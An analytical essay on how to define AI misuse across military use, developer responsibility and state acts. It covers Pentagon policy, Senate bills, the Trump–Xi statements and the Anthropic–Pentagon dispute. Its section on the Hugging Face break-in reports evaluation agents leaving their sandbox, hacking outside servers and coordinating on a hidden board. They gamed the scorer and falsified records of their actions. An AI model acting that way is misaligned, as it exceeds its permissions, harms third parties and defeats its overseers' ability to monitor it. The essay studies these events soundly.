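The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version uses the phrase "select and engage". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pentagon's approach as "appropriate human judgment". It relies on testing, training and robust design, and doesn't require a person to control every use of force directly. The directive applies to lethal autonomous weapons whether or not they contain AI.

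Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive gives little practical guidance for systems that change. The directive calls for a new review after a substantial update to a model, but doesn't define "substantial" or specify how often officials should re-examine a model that keeps learning. This matters for frontier models, which developers may replace several times a year. S. 4697 would require a new review when changes to the algorithms "materially differ" from what officials approved, which leaves much the same question open. A statute would at least be harder to weaken, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

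The researchers, from Harvard and the US Army War College, propose to define the weapons that need extra oversight by how they behave. A system would have to meet two criteria:

- It can't function without machine learning, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- A capability that depends on AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

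The second criterion covers systems that only advise, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues include Lavender, which marks targets. They exclude Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radar signals and attacks their source. Harpy is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but they group it with older weapons that use simple, predictable tracking. Gillibrand's definition would include Harpy, because it selects and engages targets, and exclude Lavender, which leaves the attack to people.

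They argue for including advisers because a human in the chain may not be much of a check. They report that people often defer to a system's mistaken recommendations, especially under time pressure. In an invented example, a model recommends 600 targets during a ten-hour shift, and one officer has one minute to approve or reject each, with no breaks. The officer is formally in charge of every strike but has little chance of noticing that a model trained on footage of forests is misidentifying vehicles in a desert. Under S. 4697, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement, but they don't have to.

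The lower limit of the behaviour-based definition is hard to place. If a commander reads an AI summary of intercepted messages before ordering a strike, the summary has arguably contributed to a decision about lethal force. The first criterion won't exclude many systems either, because almost any neural network can perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. The definition works better as a reason for testing than as a basis for a ban, and those who proposed it want it used for oversight.

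| Use | S. 4656 | S. 4697 | Behaviour-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Supplier must report incidents | General bans only | Not covered |
| Logistics | High-consequence if the secretary says so | General bans only | Not covered |
| Intelligence analysis | High-consequence if it supports lethal targeting | General bans, unless part of a weapon system | Covered if it informs lethal force |
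| Cyber operations | High-consequence if effects reach outside systems | Exempt from most rules | Covered only if tied to lethal force |
| Target recommendation | High-consequence | Regulated if part of a weapon system | Covered |
| Selection and engagement | Autonomous weapon, banned with exceptions | Autonomous weapon, regulated with exceptions | Covered if it depends on machine learning |

### Lawful use by a state

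None of these definitions specifies when an army misuses a model. One view is that an army does so only when it breaks the law. States may lawfully use force, and the law of war already sets out whom soldiers may attack and how. On this view, an army that uses a model to find an enemy tank is doing its job, as it would be if it used binoculars.

According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, defenders of the Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons see AI-powered weapons as an extension of earlier automation, which the existing rules already cover. These defenders also consider it more practical to ask for appropriate judgement than for direct human control, because some threats arrive faster than a person can react and a swarm may contain more drones than anyone can follow.

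This position uses standards that courts and military lawyers know, and it prevents a company from declaring a lawful operation to be misuse just because it dislikes the government's policy. But the law regulates what soldiers may do in more detail than how well their software must work. An army could intend to attack only lawful targets and still use a model that often mistakes buses for troop carriers. Its lawyers would then have to decide how much error is compatible with the duty to take care, because a requirement that use be lawful sets no numerical limit.

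The two Senate bills also cover misuse of AI by the Pentagon itself. S. 4697 would set up procedures for reporting "incidents of artificial intelligence misuse" inside the department. It would forbid uses that break the law or pose an unacceptable risk to a person's safety or civil liberty. S. 4656 lists misuse separately from malfunction and from use outside approved limits. Neither bill defines misuse, so an investigator would have to decide whether the term could apply to a strike that followed every rule.

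### Uses that critics would rule out

Others believe some military uses are wrong or unsafe even when they are legal. Humanitarian groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons, or at least to require "meaningful human control" over them. A developer may also limit military use of its models, as Anthropic did.

The moral objection is that a machine should not decide whether someone dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The safety objection depends on how well the system performs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mainly on the safety objection, and say that "meaningful" control is as hard to measure as "appropriate" judgement. They still want outright bans on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and on "AI generals", models that give orders to human soldiers. They think such models tend to invent facts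 and show misplaced confidence, and that soldiers tend to trust fluent, authoritative language.

Under the ban on AI generals, a model could recommend a route to a supply officer but could not order the drivers to take it, although the ladder places these two uses close together. The difference may disappear in practice if the officer always passes on the recommendation, so the researchers want performance tests as well as bans.

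Security is another argument against putting commercial models into military systems at all. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that an enemy may be able to plant false material on web pages a model learns from, or craft inputs that make it fail. Such attacks might cause a model to fail the army relying on it even when every order was lawful. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

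### Civilian models, surveillance and targeting

The third position is that discussing military use separately makes little sense, because civilian models spread military abilities to everyone. Khlaaf and colleagues, of the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, argued this in 2024, objecting to what they saw as a fixation on CBRN weapons.

Khlaaf and colleagues begin with the existing military uses of AI that posed the best-documented danger to civilians, which were in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They cite Israel's use of three such systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, they write, contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. American policy instead focused on weapons that a future model might help someone build, so it set reporting thresholds based on training computation and sought to protect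 model weights. Almost no model at the time had reached the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Executive Order 14110, so most models that armies were adapting fell outside its reporting requirements.

Khlaaf and colleagues note that developers train commercial models on personal information collected from the web or bought from brokers. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of this data by questioning a model, so keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect it. The researchers conclude that an adversary could use an ordinary commercial model for surveillance and targeting. They recommend keeping personal data out of training, and also studying whether armed forces should have separate models. They accept that military models would still make mistakes and could still reveal data through their answers.

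The complaint about neglected uses still applies to Executive Order 14409, whose cyber test would miss a model that is very good at finding people but poor at hacking. Later evidence that models help novices plan laboratory work has weakened the claim that CBRN risks are hypothetical.

The argument about training data is the weakest part. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy aren't foundation models, and treat them as a precedent. A target list requires recent information about particular people, far more than a few sentences recovered from old training data would provide. Their face recognition example is more convincing. Someone used a commercial service to find web pages matching a photograph, then had a language model work out the pictured person's name and job from the results. But the personal data came from the web at the time of the search, so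 removing it from the model's training data would have made little difference.

Boulanin and colleagues give a more physical example in their 2025 study of civilian AI. Commercial drones increasingly come with AI features that let them navigate by themselves and track people. DJI, the largest maker, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. By the study's definition this is misuse, since the maker did not intend it and objects to it. A Ukrainian soldier defending a village with a DJI drone would probably reject that description, as would anyone who thinks lawful military use can't be misuse.

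The study separately classes the effect of open release on military competition as a "structural" risk, one that arises from how AI spreads even if no individual misuses it. Publishing advanced models could help weaker armies catch up and help armed groups turn commercial drones into weapons. Withholding the models could lead states that feel left behind to respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons programmes. Boulanin and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. Among the experts they consulted, nine of 14 called generative AI "game-changing" for digital threats, but only three of 11 did for physical threats.

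Diplomats have tended to discuss civilian and military AI separately. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond its scope, while talks on autonomous weapons concentrated on systems developed for armies. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts military AI. A civilian model that an army later adapts can therefore receive little attention in either kind of forum.

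Abandoning the distinction between civilian and military would do harm, because it protects people in war. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that it is unclear how this applies to data centres, models and researchers whose work serves both civilians and armies. They want governments to agree on when these become military objectives. Drones and language models show that products can rarely be classified as civilian or military. Uses are much easier to classify, because filming a wedding with a drone is different from dropping a grenade with it.

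### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported their public differences. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported that China had used the same phrase in its account of talks in September, where it also mentioned jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

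Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the more specific claim about armed forces on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. He described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
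- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would apply at every step of the ladder, including fuel deliveries. The second is limited to major actions, which might not include an individual drone strike. The third covers only the launch of a major operation. Under it, a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to select and engage targets on their own, which S. 4656 would forbid in most cases. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe the officer who has one minute per target.

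Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement Bessent described. China's published phrase is about AI in general and doesn't mention military operations. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The two presidents may well have agreed on something, but without a text, outsiders can't tell which of Bessent's versions it was.

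An earlier agreement was narrower but clearer. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Even under that wording, a president could decide to launch after reading a target list drawn up by a model, because a human would still have made the decision. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to choose those targets.

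## What counts as an act of the developer

Before any criminal or soldier uses a model, its developer has trained it, chosen how to release it and set its safeguards. The developer may also have sold it to an army or used it in its own offices. People who define misuse by what a user does tend to treat these decisions as background. Others, including several American attorneys general, think the developer should be responsible for them.

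### From training to internal use

The earliest of these decisions is to train a model that has a dangerous ability. Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, such a model can be weaponised before anyone outside the company uses it, which would mean the developer weaponised it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, also objects to "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. By contrast, Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to people who break into computers with AI and doesn't mention whoever trained it. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary published at West Point, takes a middle position. It treats a model's ability as the upper limit of the threat, and its safeguards as what the model can "most fairly be held to account for", which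 in practice means holding the developer to account, since a model can't be fined.

Release is easier to see as an act, because the developer chooses to give the public access. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company "knowingly released and aggressively marketed" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Developers' usage policies instead treat misuse as the customer's act, since only a customer can break them. An older paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), suggests that "release" covers several different acts. It classifies the ways an AI that humanity couldn't survive might come into use, partly by whether its developers failed to recognise the danger, did not authorise its release, or did authorise it.

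People disagree more about weak safeguards because they are an omission. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional terrorist threats about as seriously as CBRN ones and to hire experts in terrorism, which assumes the companies could prevent more harm than they do. Anthropic's misuse reports focus on the people who evade its filters. Both can be right, because users are still responsible for misusing a model when the developer's safeguards are weak.

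When a developer sells a model to an army, the law of war requires the state to review it, and Schiff's bill would hold a named commander accountable for each engagement. On that view, the supplier has only sold a product. Gillibrand's bill, however, would give the supplier its own reporting duties, and Anthropic's attempt to limit military use makes sense only if the company regards the sale as partly its own act. Suppliers also have reason to worry because, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), severe harm from honest mistakes is more plausible in military work, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks.

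The last decision is to run agents inside the company. There is no customer to blame in this case, so definitions that focus on users are hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so its responsibility lies mostly in the decision to publish them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, tried almost 2,500 prompts on 27 leading models. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, and open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. The test covered only responses to single prompts.

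Critics of open release argue that a publisher knows somebody will strip the safeguards, so it can't shift all the blame to whoever does. Defenders reply that the wrongdoers are the person who strips them and the person who then uses the model, and that open models also protect people. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had begun using open-source models to reconstruct the July attack before OpenAI got in touch. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in the companies' joint announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

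That benefit may justify publishing a model, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm. Someone will almost certainly remove the model's refusals, so the publisher shouldn't count them as a precaution and should test the model with them removed. The publisher bears little responsibility if that version adds little to what people can download elsewhere, but if it adds a lot, blaming the stranger who altered the model is a poor defence.

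### The argument from foreseeability

Most attempts to hold developers responsible rely on an argument with two stated premises and one that people usually leave out:

1. When the developer acted, it could foresee harm of this kind.
2. It could have reduced the harm at a reasonable cost.
3. Anyone who can foresee serious harm and reduce it at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
4. So a developer that didn't do so shares responsibility for the harm.

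The first premise needs the words "of this kind" because a developer can foresee that gangs will try to use a model that is good at hacking, but not which hospital a gang will attack. The conclusion needs the word "shares" because the gang remains fully guilty.

A private plaintiff in Hawaii has used the argument before any particular disaster has occurred. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* complains of "foreseeable risks of harm" and asks for a pause in the state until OpenAI adopts measures that the company has said are needed. This approach is clever, because a company that has called a precaution necessary has conceded much of the first two premises. But if courts relied heavily on such statements, they would reward developers for keeping quiet about risks, and developers might soon make fewer of them.

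Some terrorism researchers doubt the first premise. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the threats people expect remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But chatbots are cheap and easy to adapt, and Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and day-to-day operations. So a developer can easily foresee that armed groups will use its model for ordinary tasks. A biological attack is harder to foresee, and in that case the premise depends on the uplift studies.

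Another objection is that, even if the harm was foreseeable, a general tool has countless uses and its maker isn't answerable for all of them, just as Toyota isn't answerable for what ISIS did with its pick-up trucks. The usual reply is that Toyota can't watch every journey, whereas the developer of a hosted model processes every request and can refuse some. Holding the developer responsible also wouldn't require it to stop making the tool, only to take reasonable precautions. The reply is much weaker for published weights, because after release the developer, like Toyota, can't monitor how its product is used.

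A developer can share responsibility for a harm that a user freely chose to cause. Nobody at the AI company wanted the extortionist to attack the hospital, but the extortionist's greater guilt doesn't by itself clear the company. If a hotel ignores complaints about broken locks and a thief robs the guests, the hotel was careless even though the thief committed the crime. The user's free choice is a stronger objection to holding the developer responsible when the user has gone to great lengths to deceive a careful developer, since there may then have been no reasonable precaution left to take.

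Developers can also say that a rival's model would have served the criminal just as well. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and if every developer may use it, nobody is held responsible for the harm they cause together. It is also a factual claim whose truth can change from month to month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" have abilities comparable to those its agents had shown. In August, the company apparently thought that most of them didn't yet have such abilities.

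### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that stop customers from using them this way. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, nobody had told them to leave the test environment.

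According to OpenAI, the agents left its network and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

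The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR found that one agent set up the main unauthorised message board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The METR investigation attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved (Greenblatt, 2026).

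OpenAI said in July that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

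Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned its goal. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt adds that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

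METR's investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it wasn't designed to show whether OpenAI had been careless. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the company's safeguards among the subjects outside the agreed scope. The evidence is also limited because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, while OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information.

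According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, and the security staff who rebuilt it wiped the board without understanding what it was. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem didn't know about the board or what it meant. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

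### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint describes the episode as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and calls it "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

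California's claims against OpenAI rest on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly endangering the public, and he doesn't need to allege that anyone there wanted Hugging Face hacked.

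OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, mentioning similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more across the major companies. But the argument also counts against OpenAI, because a problem that every laboratory had already noticed would be one that OpenAI could foresee. The company also cannot say that a rival's model would have done the same damage, because no other company's agents would have broken into Hugging Face to study OpenAI's scorer if OpenAI had stopped its tests in June.

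On the second premise, OpenAI's reduction of refusals is less damning than it sounds, since a test of hacking ability has to let the model hack. Its containment and monitoring are more open to criticism. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", so further precautions were available and the company had some idea of how much they would slow research. A court would have to decide whether they looked reasonable in June, before anyone had seen 700 agents attack a company.

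The complaint's allegations are still unproven, and at least one is disputed. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the August account, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face.

### Which definition fits the break-in

| Definition | What it requires | Does the break-in fit? |
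|---|---|---|
| NIST, misuse | Someone deliberately misuses a model to cause harm | No |
| Boulanin and colleagues, misuse | Intentional use that the creators did not intend | No |
| Executive Order 14409, section 4 | A person who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally | Doubtful, as nobody directed the entry |
| Gupta and Reddie, weaponisation by employment | Someone employs the system for harm | No |
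| Gupta and Reddie, weaponisation by capability | An immediate ability to cause harm | Yes, but it already did before the attack |
| Executive Order 14110, dual-use model | Among other routes, an ability to evade human control by deception | Arguably |

The definitions that require human intent don't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because no user misused anything and no person chose the target. Definitions based on ability do cover it, but they apply equally to a model that has never left its test environment, so they don't show whether an attack has happened. The California Attorney General's complaint does allege misuse, but by the agents rather than by a user. It says that the agents "were misusing third parties' resources".

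OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour misaligned, which is a better word for it than "mistake". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes mistakes to a lack of ability or information and predicts that better models will make fewer of them. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but some of them knew that the attack was outside their task, and more skilful agents might have got further with it.

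*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies catastrophes that kill everyone by where the intention lay: in a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nowhere. The same question works for much smaller events, including the break-in. A reader can put it under the AI if they think the agents intended it, or under "nowhere" if they think software has no intentions, without having to assume there was a malicious user.

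"A developer's failure" describes OpenAI's part better than "misuse" or "weaponisation". It means that the company didn't keep control of something it was running, and leaves open whether it took reasonable care. Some legislators were already considering this kind of failure. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that a draft bill on shutting down AI systems that escape their operators' control is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

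### Developers, distributors and governments

OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the test, so there was little doubt about which company to sue. A terrorist attack with a downloaded model would involve more parties. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, imagines that such an attack has happened and examines which earlier choices made it possible, looking for specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. The paper, co-written by Juelich, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind and sketches two hypothetical scenarios.

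An invented case shows why the division is useful. A developer publishes a model's weights after tests that overlook its skill in chemistry. A platform hosts a copy from which someone has removed the refusals, and leaves it up after complaints. A government agency receives a tip about a group that is using the copy, and doesn't follow it up. Suppose the attack can happen only if all three fail, that the chances of failure are 50%, 50% and 40%, and that they are independent:

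0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, or a 10% chance of an attack

If the developer, the platform or the agency had been certain to do its job, the chance of an attack would have been zero. Each could therefore have prevented the whole attack, and their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. Halving any one failure rate also halves the total risk, to 5%, so these figures are no reason to blame the developer more than the other two.

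What each party knows and how easily it can act are reasons to assign responsibility to one rather than another. The developer is best placed to find out what the model can do because it can test it before anyone else has a copy. The platform can see which altered versions people are downloading and can remove one with little effort, although copies may survive elsewhere. Only the government is likely to know that a particular group is planning violence. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, summarises the Belfer study as a warning that firms must act now. That is fair for the first two mistakes in the invented case, but no AI company could have followed up the tip.

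## What counts as an act of government

A government's forces can use an AI model, and its officials can pay a developer for a special version, press the developer to lift limits, direct or tolerate hackers who use one, or test a model before its public release. All of these are acts of government, but not all of them make the government responsible for what someone later does with the model.

| What the government does | Whose act is the later use? |
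|---|---|
| Its own forces use a model | The government's |
| It pays for a special version | The government's, when its forces use that version |
| It presses a developer to lift limits | The government's, when its forces use the less restricted model |
| It directs hackers | The government's, if it directed that operation |
| It tolerates hackers | The hackers', though the government may have failed in a duty to stop them |
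| It tests a model before release | The government's, including any attack it makes with what it learns |

### Hackers, contractors and the state

The usual legal test comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, whatever soldiers, spies or ministries do in their official role is an act of the state, even if they exceed their orders. If an American cyber unit uses Claude to shut down a network, that is an act of the United States, whether or not Anthropic approved.

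Conduct by private people counts as an act of a state if they were in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. A state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting the conduct as its own.

"Control" is the hardest part to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming, training and financing the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, didn't make the United States responsible for their abuses. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A UN tribunal later applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the court declined to use it for state responsibility. By the same reasoning, a spy agency that gave a criminal gang access to a frontier model wouldn't automatically be responsible for the gang's attacks on hospitals. Providing the access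 might still be unlawful in itself, as the court found arming the contras was.

The Russian influence campaign in Latin America that OpenAI described in October 2026 shows how much evidence the test requires. The operatives used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, which suggests that somebody was directing the work. If the superiors were intelligence officers, the forged documents were probably an act of the Russian state. If the superiors ran a private firm with government contracts, a lawyer would have to show that officials ordered or controlled this campaign, and a general contract to improve Russia's image might not be enough. If they worked for a rich patriot, the state isn't responsible unless it later adopted the campaign. The local recruits could have acted on a state's instructions without knowing it, because the test depends on who was in fact instructing them.

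Proving that the campaign was Russia's act wouldn't prove that Russia broke the law. The rule against intervening in another country's affairs generally requires coercion, and a false news story may not coerce anyone. The label "state-linked" in a company's report isn't a legal finding either. An AI developer can see accounts, payments and prompts, which may point to a country, but it will rarely see an order from a ministry.

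If a government merely tolerates hackers, their attacks don't count as its own acts. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far that duty binds them online.

Developers' employees can also act for a state. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment under which OpenAI engineers work inside the US military and may be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. If an engineer there adjusts a model on an officer's instructions, the adjustment is probably an act of the United States, even though the engineer is a private employee.

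### Claude in the Pentagon

Anthropic was an established military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin recounts most of this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

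In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" and to refine their models in areas including autonomous systems.

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them.

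In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy. The subsection on responsible AI in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) instructs officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

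A developer normally judges misuse by its own rules. Under the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon in effect misuses a model only if it breaks the law, and the department's lawyers are the first to interpret that law. A supplier that signs can still object to an illegal strike, but it can't object to a lawful one on the ground that the model isn't reliable enough.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised two objections in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic was also concerned that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law didn't anticipate. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection but would make the second more serious.

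### The ultimatum and the ban

Michael cited two episodes as evidence that Anthropic wanted to control operations. He said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

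Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

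Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon was asking for.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks the same day.

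Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

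Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review actions under one of them. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco later that month. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war.

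The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of act, or "manipulating" the product |
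| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim about secret access. Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The Pentagon's only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he called it a danger, that Michael had kept negotiating, and that officials were soon discussing work with Mythos. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also blocked Trump's government-wide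 ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

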